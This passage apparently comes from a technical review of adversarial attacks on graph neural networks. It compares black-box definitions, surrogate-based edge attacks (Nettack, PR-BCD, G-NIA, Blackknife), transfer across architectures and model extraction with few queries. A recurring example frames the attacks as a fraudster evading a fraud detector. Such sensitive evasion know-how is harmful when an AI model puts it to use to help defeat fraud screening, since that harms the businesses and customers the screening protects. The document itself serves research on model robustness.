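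An attacker's model can share the victim's architecture even when the attack uses no surrogate. The reinforcement-learning attack of Dai and colleagues uses a structure2vec network to choose which edges to change, and the victim in their graph classification tests is also a structure2vec model. In their node classification tests, however, the victim is a GCN, and the attack still comes within half a percentage point of the best possible result on Cora. A shared architecture therefore seems not to have been essential, probably because the attacker's network learns from the victim's predictions.

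The assumption can also enter through the theory. Ma, Deng and Mei (2021), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem*, forbid all queries and hide the weights. Their attacker picks a small set S of nodes and adds the same small change to the features of each. Under a simplifying assumption about ReLU, they show that the victim misclassifies node j when

Σ B_ji > θ_j

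where the sum runs over the nodes i in S. B_ji is the probability that a random walk from j ends at i after L steps, where L is the number of layers in the victim. The threshold θ_j measures how hard it is to change j's label. It depends on the weights, which the attacker doesn't have, so Ma, Deng and Mei assume that the thresholds follow a uniform or normal distribution. The attacker then adds nodes to S one at a time, each time choosing the node that most increases the expected number of errors.

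The attacker can compute B from the graph alone, but only by assuming that the victim averages over neighbours, as a GCN does, and by choosing a value for L. The attacker uses this assumed architecture in place of the information that other attacks get from queries. The assumption needn't be exactly right, since the attack also beat the baselines on a GAT and on JKNet, a GNN that combines the outputs of several layers.

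An experiment can avoid a match between surrogate and victim by excluding the surrogate's architecture from the victims. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) does this outside the graph literature. Its attacker trains an XGBoost model, which is built from decision trees, and never queries the victims, which include both language models and conventional classifiers. XGBoost is never a victim, and the paper repeats the experiments with two other kinds of surrogate. This attacker therefore assumes almost nothing about the victims' architecture. The assumptions about data are less realistic, since the surrogate is trained on the same portion of the data as the victims and the attacker knows which features they use.

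### What graph papers mean by "black-box"

Ma, Deng and Mei write that the definition of a black-box attack "varies much across literature". Dai and colleagues define it by the attacker's access to the victim's outputs. In their practical black-box setting, the attacker can query the victim about the input under attack and sees either confidence scores or hard labels. In their restricted black-box setting, the attacker can query some inputs but has to attack others without testing the changes first. A shop in the restricted setting could query the accounts of past buyers, but would have to disguise a new account without testing the disguise.

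The restriction made a clear difference on Cora, where the attacker could delete one edge within two steps of the target. With queries allowed, accuracy fell from 81.0% to about 71% whether the attacker saw gradients, scores or only labels. The best possible deletions would have lowered it to 70.7%, so seeing gradients or scores could add little. On nodes the attacker could not query, the attack lowered accuracy from 80.2% to 75.0%, a little over half of the drop to 70.8% that the best possible deletions would have caused.

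None of these settings specifies what the attacker knows about the architecture. Other papers use "restricted black-box" differently. In *A Restricted Black-box Adversarial Framework Towards Attacking Graph Embedding Models* (2019), the attacker sees no predictions or labels, and attacks that need predictions count as white-box. Dai and colleagues' practical black-box attacks would be white-box under that convention. In *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (2020), "restricted black-box" means that the attacker has no prior knowledge of the victim model.

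Papers also differ in what they mean by a "strict" black-box setting. For Ma, Deng and Mei, the strictest black-box setting allows no queries. *Dagger* also describes its setting as strict, but its attacker can obtain hard labels for nodes in a limited part of the graph. *Blackknife* uses "strict black-box" for an attacker without access to the victim's gradients, scores or internal representations.

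Surveys differ on which kind of knowledge separates grey-box from black-box attacks. In *A Survey of Adversarial Learning on Graphs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) give knowledge of the architecture alone as an example of grey-box access. Their black-box attacker knows nothing about the model and can make only a limited number of queries. They grade knowledge of the data separately, as perfect, moderate or minimal. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks in computer vision, also counts an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights as grey-box.

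Ngo and colleagues define the categories differently. Their grey-box attacker has the training data and labels, while their black-box attacker has neither the labels nor the weights. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022), an attack is black-box if the weights are unknown, even if the attacker has the training labels. These differences affect how the surveys classify particular attacks. The next table compares the classifications of Metattack, its predecessor Nettack, and FGA (an attack that follows the gradients of a GCN) in *A Comprehensive Survey* and in the survey by Jin and colleagues.

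| Attack | Jin and colleagues | *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* |
|---|---|---|
| Nettack | Grey-box | Black-box |
| Metattack | Grey-box | Black-box |
| FGA | White-box | White-box and black-box |

Ngo and colleagues include FGA among the grey-box attacks they test, so it has appeared under all three labels.

The surveys even disagree about whether a black-box attacker can poison a model. *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data* (2018) says they generally can't, because they can only query a model that already exists. The 2022 survey says poisoning is black-box by nature, because the victim's weights don't exist yet when the attacker changes the data.

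Claims to be the first black-box attack also depend on how "black-box" is defined. *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) presents its method, which replaces the true labels with predicted ones, as the first gradient-based black-box attack on graphs. But Metattack used a surrogate's gradients two years earlier without querying the victim. The 2021 claim holds only if an attack that uses the true training labels, as Metattack does, doesn't count as black-box.

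Nettack's "limited knowledge" experiments, in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (2018), are also confusing, because they restrict how much of the graph the attacker sees, not what the attacker knows about the model. In its black-box experiments, *Revisiting Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification* (2022) designs changes on a GCN and tests them on other GNNs, so "black-box" there does imply that the surrogate and the victim have different architectures.

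### A taxonomy without architecture

Research on image classifiers has a more systematic account of what attackers know. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), classified 164 black-box attacks along four axes:

| Axis | Categories |
|---|---|
| Query access | None, or interactive |
| Detail of the answers | Hard label, scores for the top k classes, or scores for all classes |
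| Quality of the attacker's data | No, partial or complete overlap with the victim's training distribution |
| Quantity of the attacker's data | Too little or enough to train a useful model |

Architecture is not among them, although Suya and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may know different amounts about it. They treat access to pre-trained models as a sub-axis and classify these models by how closely their training data resemble the victim's. Two attackers can therefore fall into the same category even if only one has a surrogate with the victim's architecture.

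This omission is easier to justify for images than for graphs. An attacker can download many good image classifiers with different architectures and design an attack that works on all of them. Suya and colleagues warn that suitable pre-trained models may not exist in other fields, especially those where security is critical. Fraud detection is probably one such field. They also note that identifying the victim's architecture, or just its family, can improve an attack, particularly when the attacker's data closely resemble the victim's.

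Suya and colleagues mainly object that researchers often compare a new attack with older ones that relied on less knowledge. They tested this on ODS-RGF, an attack that combines queries with four surrogates. Its inventors had compared it with the Square Attack, which makes random changes to an image, keeps those that help and uses no surrogates. Suya and colleagues gave the Square Attack the same four surrogates in the simplest way they could, by first trying adversarial images designed on the surrogates and then running the Square Attack only on the images that had failed to transfer.

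| Attack | Uses surrogates | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | No | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack with surrogates | Yes | 100% | 117 |

ODS-RGF seemed to halve the number of queries. But when the older attack was given the same surrogates, it needed less than a tenth as many queries as ODS-RGF and succeeded more often. The apparent advance came from the extra knowledge, which ODS-RGF used poorly. A comparison in graph research could mislead in the same way if a new attack had a well-matched GCN surrogate and the older one had none.

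A second comparison shows that more information doesn't guarantee a stronger attack. Suya and colleagues adapted the Square Attack to the setting where the attacker sees only the top class and its score. It clearly beat the NES attack of Ilyas and colleagues, the only earlier attack designed for that setting. But SignFlip, which uses only the label, mostly did better than both. An attack's success rate therefore shows how valuable a piece of information is only if the attack uses that information well.

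### Other knowledge that attackers get for free

Some experiments hide the architecture but give the attacker other useful information, such as the victim's training data or the number of classes. In 2025, researchers measured the effect of this information on attacks against image classifiers. The victims were pre-trained ImageNet models. The researchers trained surrogates on scraped images that did not overlap with the victims' training data, then trained generators to produce perturbations that fool these surrogates. For comparison, they repeated the attack with surrogates that shared the victims' training data and all 1,000 classes.

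The table shows the average drop in the victims' accuracy, in per cent. All the ensembles also include MobileNet-V3 and DenseNet-121.

| Other surrogates in the ensemble | Scraped, 2 classes | Scraped, 14 classes | Scraped, 24 classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 33.63 | 40.33 | 53.89 | 57.80 |
| VGG-11 and VGG-16 | – | 54.71 | 57.13 | 67.50 |
| ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 | – | 61.02 | 58.11 | 71.93 |

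The surrogates' architectures are the same across each row, so the differences come from the data and classes. Sharing both with the victim added between 4 and 14 points compared with using 24 scraped classes. For the smallest ensemble, going from 2 to 24 scraped classes added much more, about 20 points. The last column changes both the data and the classes, so the experiment can't separate their effects. But it shows that evaluations overstate what an outsider could do when they let the surrogate share the victim's data and classes.

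Victims with more classes were also easier to fool. When the researchers swapped the roles and attacked the models trained on scraped images, accuracy fell by an average of 31% for victims with two classes and 50% for those with 25. The fraud detector has only two classes, but these results for images may not carry over to graphs.

*Group Property Inference Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks* (2022) lists the number of classes among what its attacker knows. This assumption is harmless for the fraud detector, since any customer can see that there are two possible answers. Assumptions about data give the attacker more. Podhajski and colleagues assume that the attacker has an unlabelled graph drawn from the same distribution as the victim's training graph, which they describe as standard in the literature. A shop that sees only its own buyers' recent payments would struggle to get such a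 graph.

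## Attacks on graph neural networks designed on a substitute GCN

An attacker who has a suitable graph can train a surrogate model on it and design the attack against that model, without querying the victim. In research on GNNs, the surrogate is usually a GCN, whatever the victim's architecture.

### Why the GCN became the default

Ngo and colleagues list the surrogate and original victim models for six widely cited attacks on a graph's edges. Two of them, Nettack and FGA, appeared in the previous section. PGD lets each possible edge take any value between 0 and 1 during the search, then converts each value to 0 or 1. PR-BCD does the same for one random block of possible edges at a time, which saves memory. SGA searches only a small part of the graph around the target, and GOttack considers only edges that fit certain structural patterns.

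| Attack | Surrogate | Victims in the original paper |
|---|---|---|
| Nettack | GCN | GCN and two other models |
| FGA | GCN | GCN and five node-embedding methods |
| PGD | GCN | GCN |
| PR-BCD | GCN | GCN and eight others, several of them GCNs with a defence |
| SGA | SGC | GCN, SGC, GAT, GraphSAGE and Cluster-GCN |
| GOttack | GCN | GCN, GIN, GraphSAGE and four defended GCNs |

All six papers tested their attacks on a GCN, and the PGD paper tested no other architecture. Only two included GraphSAGE, one included GAT and one included GIN. Much of the early evidence that these attacks work therefore comes from experiments in which the surrogate and the victim were both GCNs.

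Researchers had sensible reasons to use a GCN as the surrogate, even if they didn't believe that real systems are GCNs. The GCN was already one of the most popular GNNs. It has only two learned matrices, and without its activation function it reduces to a single formula that an attacker can evaluate quickly. Nettack used that formula in 2018 and became a standard baseline, so later researchers had a reason to keep the same surrogate when they compared their attacks with it. None of these reasons is evidence of which model a fraud-screening company runs.

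### How Nettack chooses an edge

Nettack starts from a GCN that the attacker has trained on the graph and its known labels. Like Metattack's surrogate, this GCN has no ReLU and a single weight matrix, W. Nettack also drops the softmax, because softmax never changes which class has the highest score. The class scores of all nodes are then

S = Â²XW

In the simplified GCN, the product XW gives every node a score for each class, based only on its own features. The target's final scores are a weighted sum of these scores over all nodes within two steps, with weights given by the target's row of Â². Adding an edge can bring new nodes into this sum.

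Nettack measures how safe the current label of a target t is by its margin:

m(t) = S(t, c) − S(t, c′)

Here c is the target's true class and c′ is the wrong class with the highest score. A negative margin means that the surrogate misclassifies the target. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, give Nettack's objective in this form, with the sign reversed. The search for edges then has four steps:

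1. List the permitted changes, for example every edge that the attacker could add or delete at the target.
2. For each change, work out the new Â and the new margin, keeping W fixed.
3. Apply the change that lowers the margin most.
4. Start again from the changed graph, until the edge budget runs out.

Nettack can score changes to node features in the same way. Taking the best single change each time doesn't guarantee the best combination.

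The simplification reduces the computation needed for step 2. Edge changes don't affect XW, so the attacker computes it once and then recomputes only the target's row of Â² for each candidate edge. In the experiments of Ngo and colleagues, choosing one edge for one target took about 0.4 seconds on Cora and about 21 minutes on OGB-Arxiv, which has far more candidates. However, the simplification means that Nettack ranks edges by their effect on a linear GCN, and this ranking may not match their effect on the victim.

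### One edge, two architectures

Suppose each node has a single feature, and a model assigns a node to class A if its output is positive and to class B if it is negative. The target and its two neighbours all have the feature 1. The attacker may add one edge.

For a surrogate that takes a plain average over the target and its neighbours, the output before the attack is (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1. Linking the target to a node with the feature −1 would lower it to 0.5. Linking it to a node with the feature −4 gives

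(1 + 1 + 1 − 4)/4 = −0.25

Deleting an existing edge would leave the output at 1, so Nettack's procedure would choose the edge to the −4 node, which flips the label from A to B on this model.

Now suppose the victim uses a rule more like GraphSAGE's and adds half the mean of the neighbours' features to the target's own feature. Its output before the attack is 1 + ½ × 1 = 1.5. After the attack, the neighbours' mean is (1 + 1 − 4)/3, or about −0.67, so the output is about 1 − 0.33 = 0.67 and the label stays A.

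The chosen edge has still pushed the output in the right direction. If the attacker kept linking the target to nodes with the feature −4, the fourth such edge would make this victim's output negative too. The wrong guess about the architecture has made the edge budget too small.

The example simplifies both architectures. A real GCN usually has two layers and gives well-connected neighbours less weight. GraphSAGE learns how much to rely on a node's own features and on its neighbours', so the factor of one half is only an illustration. With a factor above 1.5, the single edge would have flipped this victim's label too. So a GraphSAGE model is not automatically safer, and its resistance depends on what it learned in training.

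### Testing GCN-based attacks on other victims

Ngo and colleagues tested the six attacks, along with a naive baseline of their own, on a GCN, GraphSAGE, GIN and PNA, a GNN that combines several ways of summarising a node's neighbours. They used more than three-quarters of their training runs to choose settings for the surrogates and victims, and the rest for the attacks. Their grey-box attacker, who has the training data and labels, is better placed than the fraudster.

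The baseline uses no surrogate. For each change, it randomly chooses whether to add or delete an edge. To add one, it randomly samples nodes and links the target to the sampled node with the most connections. To delete one, it samples the target's neighbours and removes the link to the one whose neighbourhood has the largest feature values.

The next table gives the share of Cora targets that each victim misclassified after two edge changes in the evasion setting. Every victim had classified all of its targets correctly before the attack.

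| Victim | PR-BCD | Nettack | FGA | Naive baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 53.9% | 49.6% | 46.1% | 22.5% |
| GIN | 40.5% | 45.2% | 31.1% | 37.1% |
| GraphSAGE | 35.5% | 41.9% | 31.1% | 34.0% |
| PNA | 43.1% | 49.9% | 40.4% | 41.6% |

PR-BCD was the strongest of these attacks on the GCN but fell behind Nettack on the other three models. The results were similar across three citation graphs and budgets of one to five changes, where PR-BCD's average rank among the seven attacks was 2.47 on the GCN, 3.73 on GIN, 3.93 on GraphSAGE and 4.60 on PNA. Even on the GCN, it beat Nettack only on Cora and Citeseer. On Pubmed, with two changes, it fooled the GCN 36.5% of the time, compared with 55.7% for Nettack.

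Architecture mismatch is the more likely explanation for PR-BCD doing worse on the other three architectures than on the GCN. If those architectures were simply harder to fool, the baseline would probably have done worse on them too, but it did better on all three. The comparison is confounded, however, because the baseline adds links to well-connected nodes, and a GCN's normalisation gives those nodes less weight. A direct test would attack GraphSAGE with both a GCN surrogate and a GraphSAGE surrogate, which the benchmark doesn't do.

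Nettack also uses a GCN surrogate, but a mismatch with the victim's architecture hurt it much less. On Cora it did about as well against PNA as against the GCN and lost about eight points against GraphSAGE. It had the best average rank on all four victims. Perhaps PR-BCD exploits details peculiar to one trained GCN that Nettack's linear formula ignores, but the experiments don't test this.

The baseline sometimes beat the more elaborate attacks. With two changes on Cora, it beat FGA on every victim except the GCN, though its lead on PNA was too small to mean much. With a single change, it was the best of all seven attacks against PNA on all three citation graphs. Its advantage usually disappeared with larger budgets. With five changes on Cora, FGA fooled GraphSAGE 55.3% of the time and the baseline 41.9%. Against models with a built-in defence, the baseline still had the highest success rate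 in 19 of 45 evasion settings. If an attack beats a weak baseline only when the victim is a GCN, much of its apparent strength comes from the substitute and the victim sharing an architecture.

### Does GraphSAGE resist best?

On the three citation graphs, GraphSAGE was the most resistant victim. Averaged over all budgets, Nettack made GraphSAGE misclassify 44.8% of targets in the evasion setting, compared with 48.5% for GIN, the next most resistant. In the poisoning setting, the rates were 48.0% for GraphSAGE and 53.4% to 57.4% for the others. This fits the worked example, in which keeping a node's own feature separate protects it from a bad neighbour.

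The order was different on OGB-Arxiv, the largest graph in the benchmark of Ngo and colleagues. With five changes, SGA fooled GraphSAGE 71.3% of the time and the GCN 58.7%, even though SGA's surrogate is a simplified GCN. PR-BCD fooled GraphSAGE less often than the GCN, 28.0% of the time compared with 39.3%. These results come from a single split of the data into training and test nodes, and only three of the seven attacks finished within the 120-hour limit. Even so, they show that GraphSAGE's resistance depends on more than its architecture.

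### When a correct guess isn't enough

Squirrel and Chameleon are networks of Wikipedia pages in which linked pages tend to belong to different classes. On Squirrel, a single change by PR-BCD fooled the GCN 69.9% of the time. Nettack, the best attack on the citation graphs, fooled it only 1.9% of the time, although its surrogate had the right architecture. Nettack fooled GraphSAGE 19.1% of the time, even with the wrong architecture for its surrogate. On Chameleon, Nettack fooled the GCN 3.1% of the time.

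FGA was the best attack on these two graphs overall, and the naive baseline came second. The ranking from the citation graphs was therefore close to useless here. The fraud detector's graph is probably heterophilous too, so an attacker who correctly guessed that the detector was a GCN, and chose Nettack because it did well on Cora, could fail almost completely.

The choice of target nodes also changes the results. Many papers follow the Nettack experiments and target ten nodes that the victim classifies with a large margin, ten with a small margin and 20 chosen at random. Ngo and colleagues instead used 50 targets, including the ten best-connected and ten least-connected nodes that the victim classified correctly. This lowered the attacks' success rate by an average of 9.8 percentage points. The difference was about 26 points for PR-BCD against a GCN on Pubmed with three changes.

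Well-connected nodes are hard to attack because each new edge adds only one neighbour to the many they already have. On Cora, averaged over the four victims and three of the strongest attacks, nodes with one link were misclassified 88% of the time and nodes with 14 links 6% of the time. In the worked example, the target has two neighbours with the feature 1. If it had 20, the edge to the −4 node would lower the plain average only from 1 to about 0.77.

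The victim's settings also affect how often attacks succeed. A company would normally try several configurations and deploy the one that does best on validation data, but many attack papers use a victim with fixed settings. In the benchmark, success rates against tuned and fixed victims differed by 5.2 points on average, and by as much as 19 in individual cases. Tuned victims were generally easier to fool on Cora and Citeseer, but on Pubmed tuning sometimes made them more robust. GraphSAGE and GIN differed by less than four points under Nettack, so a test with one fixed configuration of each could easily have ranked them in the wrong order.

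### When an attack should transfer

Many papers assume that an attack will transfer without explaining why. *Attack by Unlearning* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2026) considers an attacker who plants nodes in the training graph and later demands their deletion, so that removing their influence damages the model. The attacker knows only that the victim is a GNN. The paper assumes that the surrogate and the victim have "similar learning behavior", even if their architectures differ.

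Mafi and colleagues offer a more specific account, for attacks that change node features and leave the edges alone. They start from the same simplification as Nettack, a GCN without activation functions. If ΔX is the attacker's change to the feature matrix and the GCN has L layers, the class scores change by

Â^L ΔX W

The attacker wants the largest possible change in the scores. The budget γ limits the sum of the squared feature changes. An optimal solution is

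ΔX = √γ · v w₁ᵀ

The vector v has one entry per node and determines each node's share of the budget. The vector w₁ has one entry per feature and determines which features to change and in what proportions. Mafi and colleagues call this the separation principle because v depends only on the graph and w₁ depends only on the model's weights.

The entry of v for node i is proportional to √dᵢ, where dᵢ again counts the node's neighbours including itself. A node with 16 neighbours therefore receives a change twice as large as one with four. The entries take this form because the GCN's blending leaves this pattern unchanged through any number of layers, while in a connected graph it shrinks every pattern at right angles to it. In one round of blending, node i receives √dⱼ/√(dᵢdⱼ) = 1/√dᵢ from each neighbour j, and the dᵢ contributions add up to dᵢ/√dᵢ = √dᵢ, the node's original value. The vector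 w₁ is the combination of features that W amplifies most.

Changing the features of a well-connected node is effective because the change spreads to its many neighbours. This is consistent with the finding that such nodes are themselves hard to fool, since their output blends information from all their neighbours.

The separation suggests when an attack on one architecture should work on another. The attacker can compute v from the graph alone, so it is the same for any victim on that graph. The other part, w₁, comes from the surrogate's weights. The attack should transfer if other models trained on the same data respond most strongly to roughly the same combination of features, and otherwise it should become weaker.

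To test this, Mafi and colleagues designed attacks on a two-layer GCN and applied them to GAT, GraphSAGE, JKNet and APPNP. APPNP makes a prediction for each node and then spreads the predictions along the edges. The study reports a transfer ratio, which is the victim's drop in accuracy divided by the GCN's. A ratio of 100% means the attack lowered both models' accuracy equally.

| Graph | Feature values | Accuracy lost by the GCN | Transfer ratio for the other four |
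|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | Continuous | 57.4 points | 97.5–101.6% |
| Pubmed | Continuous | 43.7 points | 99.5–103.8% |
| Cora | Binary | 17.2 points | 27–73% |
| Citeseer | Binary | 12.5 points | 20–43% |

The paper summarises the results on the binary graphs as 21–69%, slightly narrower than the range in its detailed results. On Cora, the ratio for GraphSAGE was 27%, so an attack that lowered the GCN's accuracy by 17 points lowered GraphSAGE's by fewer than five. An attacker who tested only on a GCN would have badly overestimated the attack's effect on GraphSAGE.

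The contrast may also have arisen because the attacks on continuous features were much stronger. With the same budget, they did more than three times as much damage on Cora-ML as on Cora, and an attack that pushes most nodes far past the decision boundary can succeed even with a poor surrogate. In the earlier example, if the attacker could link the target to a node with the feature −40, the plain average would fall to −9.25 and the GraphSAGE-style output to about −5.3. Both labels would flip despite the difference between the architectures.

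But attack strength can't be the whole explanation. On Cora, a simple gradient attack called FGM lowered the GCN's performance by 16.0 points, about as much as the closed-form attack did, but it transferred very differently, with transfer ratios between 70% and 91%. This supports Mafi and colleagues' view that w₁ was too specific to the GCN on the binary graphs.

An ablation also supports the claim that the attack needs both parts. On Cora-ML, the optimal attack lowered the GCN's accuracy from 85.5% to 28.1%. With a random vector in place of v, accuracy fell only to 74.3%, and with a random vector in place of w₁ it hardly changed. The part that every architecture shares therefore does little damage by itself, so an attacker still needs a surrogate whose weights resemble the victim's.

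The theorem has two limits that matter for the fraud example. First, it doesn't cover changes to edges, which Mafi and colleagues leave to future work, so it can't explain why Nettack's edges transfer better than PR-BCD's. Second, the optimal attack changes the features of every node in the graph, while a fraudster controls only a few accounts. For an attacker with limited access, they divide the budget among the nodes within reach in the same proportions as in the optimal attack. In tests with about 100 such nodes, this worked better than dividing the budget evenly or at random, but they don't prove it is the best choice.

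### An earlier case: injecting one node

The contrast between continuous and binary features had already appeared in *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (Tao, Cao and colleagues, 2021). The paper introduced G-NIA, which adds one node and one edge to make the victim misclassify a target. One small neural network generates the new node's features from the surrogate's representation of the target and the surrogate's weights for two classes, the true one and the most likely wrong one. A second network links the new node to either the target or one of the target's neighbours.

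Both networks train on many targets in advance, so G-NIA doesn't have to solve a new optimisation problem for each attack. It ran about 500 times faster than a method that does, with similar success.

In the black-box tests, the attacker had no access to the victim's architecture, weights or outputs, and designed the attacks on a substitute GCN. The table gives the victims' misclassification rates.

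| Victim | Condition | Reddit | ogbn-products | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | No attack | 8.5% | 24.3% | 21.1% |
| GAT | G-NIA | 94.6% | 95.0% | 36.5% |
| APPNP | No attack | 6.7% | 18.6% | 19.9% |
| APPNP | G-NIA | 99.9% | 99.1% | 28.9% |

Using the wrong architecture hardly weakened the attack on Reddit, a network of posts, or ogbn-products, a network of items that Amazon customers bought together. Both have continuous features. On Citeseer, whose features record which words a paper contains, the attack designed on a GCN added only 9 to 15 points to the error rate. When Tao and colleagues designed the attack on APPNP using APPNP itself, the model's error rate on Citeseer reached 41.5%, so the mismatch had removed more than half of the added errors.

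The limits on the new node's features probably explain part of this difference. On the continuous graphs, each feature could take any value between the smallest and largest in the data, and Reddit has 602 features. On Citeseer, the new node could contain only a limited number of words. The greater freedom on Reddit could lead an attacker to overshoot the decision boundary, like the −40 node in the example.

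A fraudster's options then depend on what kind of features an account has and how freely the fraudster can set them. Payment amounts and times are continuous and partly under the fraudster's control, while the age of an account or a verified address is much harder to choose.

### Attacking without a GCN and without queries

*Blackknife*, the query-free attack on graphs with several types of nodes and edges, uses a surrogate with a separate weight matrix for each type of edge, because an ordinary GCN would treat all edges alike. In a film database, for example, the surrogate uses one matrix for links to actors and another for links to directors. It still averages over neighbours within each type, so it is closely related to the GCN.

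The attack searches for swaps that each delete one of the target's edges and add another of the same type, so the target keeps the same number of edges of every type and looks less suspicious. During the search, each possible change has a value between 0 and 1, and gradients from the surrogate raise the values of the most damaging changes. The attack also avoids adding neighbours whose features are less similar to the target's than those of the neighbours it removes. Meanwhile, a separate classifier learns to recognise altered graphs, and the attack adjusts its swaps to evade it.

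The experiments used three datasets and five victim architectures designed for this kind of graph. With up to three swaps, the attack's success rates were 74–84% on ACM, a network of research papers, 67–73% on DBLP, a network of authors, and 54–70% on the film database IMDB. The same type of surrogate worked against all five victims, and the attack had the highest average success in 41 of 45 comparisons with three other methods.

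HGAttack, one of those methods, also designs its changes on a surrogate, and they transferred unevenly. On ACM, with the same number of edge changes, it succeeded 95% of the time against SeHGNN but only 30% of the time against RE-GNN. A test on only one of these models would have made HGAttack look like either the best attack or a weak one, depending on the model.

*Blackknife* would have had some of its success without a surrogate. Against the victim HGT, three random swaps per target succeeded about 32% of the time on ACM, 39% on IMDB and 41% on DBLP (calculated from the reported differences), compared with 84%, 63% and 69% for the optimised attack. On IMDB and DBLP, an attacker who knew nothing about the victim's architecture and trained no model could therefore have achieved more than half of the optimised attack's success rate.

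The attacker also knows the targets' true labels, the features of each target's neighbours, and the features of the nodes they may link it to. A fraudster knows which of their own accounts are fraudulent, so the assumption about labels is more realistic here than in most settings. But if all the targets are fraudulent, they provide examples of only one class, and the fraudster would also need legitimate accounts with known labels to train a useful surrogate.

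## Copying a graph neural network with few queries

A fraudster who lacks labelled accounts can get labels from the victim through an extraction attack. Under a tight query limit, the attack's success depends on how much the surrogate can learn from each answer. The first extraction attacks on GNNs used hundreds or thousands of answers, and most also assumed the victim was a GCN.

### What earlier extraction attacks assumed

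*Adversarial Model Extraction on Graph Neural Networks* (DeFazio and Ramesh, 2019) gives the attacker one node, everything within two steps of it, and knowledge of how often each feature occurs in each class. The attacker overwrites these nodes' features to resemble one class, links all the nodes to one another, and records the victim's labels. After doing this many times for every class, the attacker trains a surrogate on all the altered copies.

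On Cora, ten copies for each of the seven classes gave an average fidelity of 77%. These seventy copies, of about 46 nodes each, produce some 3,200 labels, which is more than the number of nodes in Cora. The alterations would also be easy to notice. DeFazio and Ramesh note that in a social network, where people often have hundreds of friends, controlling everyone within two steps of one person could take 10,000 cooperating users. The victim and the surrogate were both two-layer GCNs, an assumption DeFazio and Ramesh call "overly simplifying".

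Wu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, kept a two-layer GCN for both the victim and the copy but varied the attacker's data. Their seven attacks differ in whether the attacker has node features, edges, or a "shadow" graph, a separate graph from the same domain. The attack with the highest fidelity reached 90% on Cora, 85% on Citeseer and 89% on Pubmed. In that attack, the attacker knows the features of about 25% of the nodes and the edges around them, and gets hard labels for those nodes.

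On Cora, the attacker got labels for 677 nodes, a quarter of the graph, from a victim trained on only 140 labelled nodes. On Pubmed, the attacker got about 4,900 labels from a victim trained on 60. An attacker who could get even a small fraction of those labels elsewhere could train an accurate model without the victim.

In *Model Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks*, Shen, He and colleagues (2021) dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the victim's architecture and tested all nine pairings of GIN, GAT and GraphSAGE as victim and surrogate. But their attacker gets more detailed answers: class probabilities, node embeddings, or two-dimensional projections of the embeddings, which some services provide for plotting. The surrogate learns to reproduce these outputs. Shen and colleagues assume the attacker also knows the true classes of the queried nodes and uses them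 to train a classifier on top of the surrogate. The attacker queries 30% of the nodes, while the victim trained on 20%, so the attacker could have used the true classes to train a competing model without any queries.

*Unveiling the Secrets without Data* (Zhuang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that needs no real data. A generator network produces graphs, the victim returns hard labels for them, and the attacker trains a surrogate on the labelled graphs. One version of the attack improves the generator by estimating the victim's gradients from extra queries, and another uses only the surrogate's gradients. A third trains two surrogates and steers the generator towards graphs on which they disagree, because at least one of them must then differ from the victim.

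An attack that invents its own data needs many queries. When Podhajski and colleagues limited this attack to 100 node labels, its surrogate reached 13.6% accuracy on Reddit and 55.5% on Physics, a network of co-authors. About half of the nodes in Physics belong to one class, so always guessing that class would have done nearly as well.

### Getting most of the surrogate without queries

Podhajski and colleagues add a head to the surrogate's encoder. The head is a small classifier that turns the encoder's vector for each node into a class. The attacker obtains the encoder without contacting the victim and uses all the queries to train the head.

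In the inductive setting, the encoder is a five-layer GCN with random, untrained weights. This can work because only the weight matrices are random. Each layer still averages over the node's neighbours, and a wide random matrix roughly preserves which nodes resemble each other. Nodes with similar features and similar neighbours therefore get similar vectors, and the head can learn which vectors go with which class.

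Earlier research had already measured this effect using heads trained on true labels. On Reddit, a random GCN encoder gave 93.3% accuracy and a trained one 94.0%. In the transductive setting, the difference was much larger, 69.3% against 82.3% on Cora. Podhajski and colleagues therefore train the transductive encoder by self-supervised learning, which finds useful representations in the graph without any labels. The attack then has four steps:

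1. Compute the encoder's vector for every node in the attacker's own graph.
2. Use k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby vectors, to form as many clusters as there are queries.
3. Query the node closest to the centre of each cluster.
4. Train the head on the returned labels and leave the encoder unchanged.

Clustering makes it more likely that the answers will cover every class. Suppose 1% of accounts are fraudulent. A random sample of 100 accounts has a 37% chance of containing no fraud, and a surrogate trained without the label "fraud" can't learn to predict it. If the fraudulent accounts form a cluster of their own, the attacker will query one of them. On CS, another co-authorship graph, selected queries covered more classes than random ones when the budget was small.

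### Results with 100 queries and with ten

The table gives accuracy for a GraphSAGE victim and GCN surrogates with 100 hard labels. For the end-to-end column, the attacker trained the whole surrogate on the victim's answers to random queries.

| Graph | Victim | End-to-end | Random encoder, random queries | Random encoder, selected queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 94.8% | 47.0% | 76.9% | 82.5% |
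| CS | 93.9% | 73.6% | 74.2% | 78.4% |
| Physics | 96.0% | 89.9% | 86.0% | 91.2% |
| Photo | 93.0% | 81.2% | 85.0% | 86.8% |
| WikiCS | 72.5% | 61.6% | 63.0% | 65.5% |

On Reddit, using a random, untrained encoder raised accuracy by 30 points over end-to-end training, and selecting the queries added another six. On Physics, the untrained encoder lowered accuracy by four points, and selecting the queries then raised it by five. Podhajski and colleagues do not report end-to-end training with selected queries, so on Physics the untrained encoder may have been useful mainly for choosing the queries.

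The rule for selecting nodes also made a large difference. Entropy sampling, which queries the nodes with the least certain predictions, reached only 56.4% on Physics. With so few labels, typical nodes seem to be more informative than uncertain ones.

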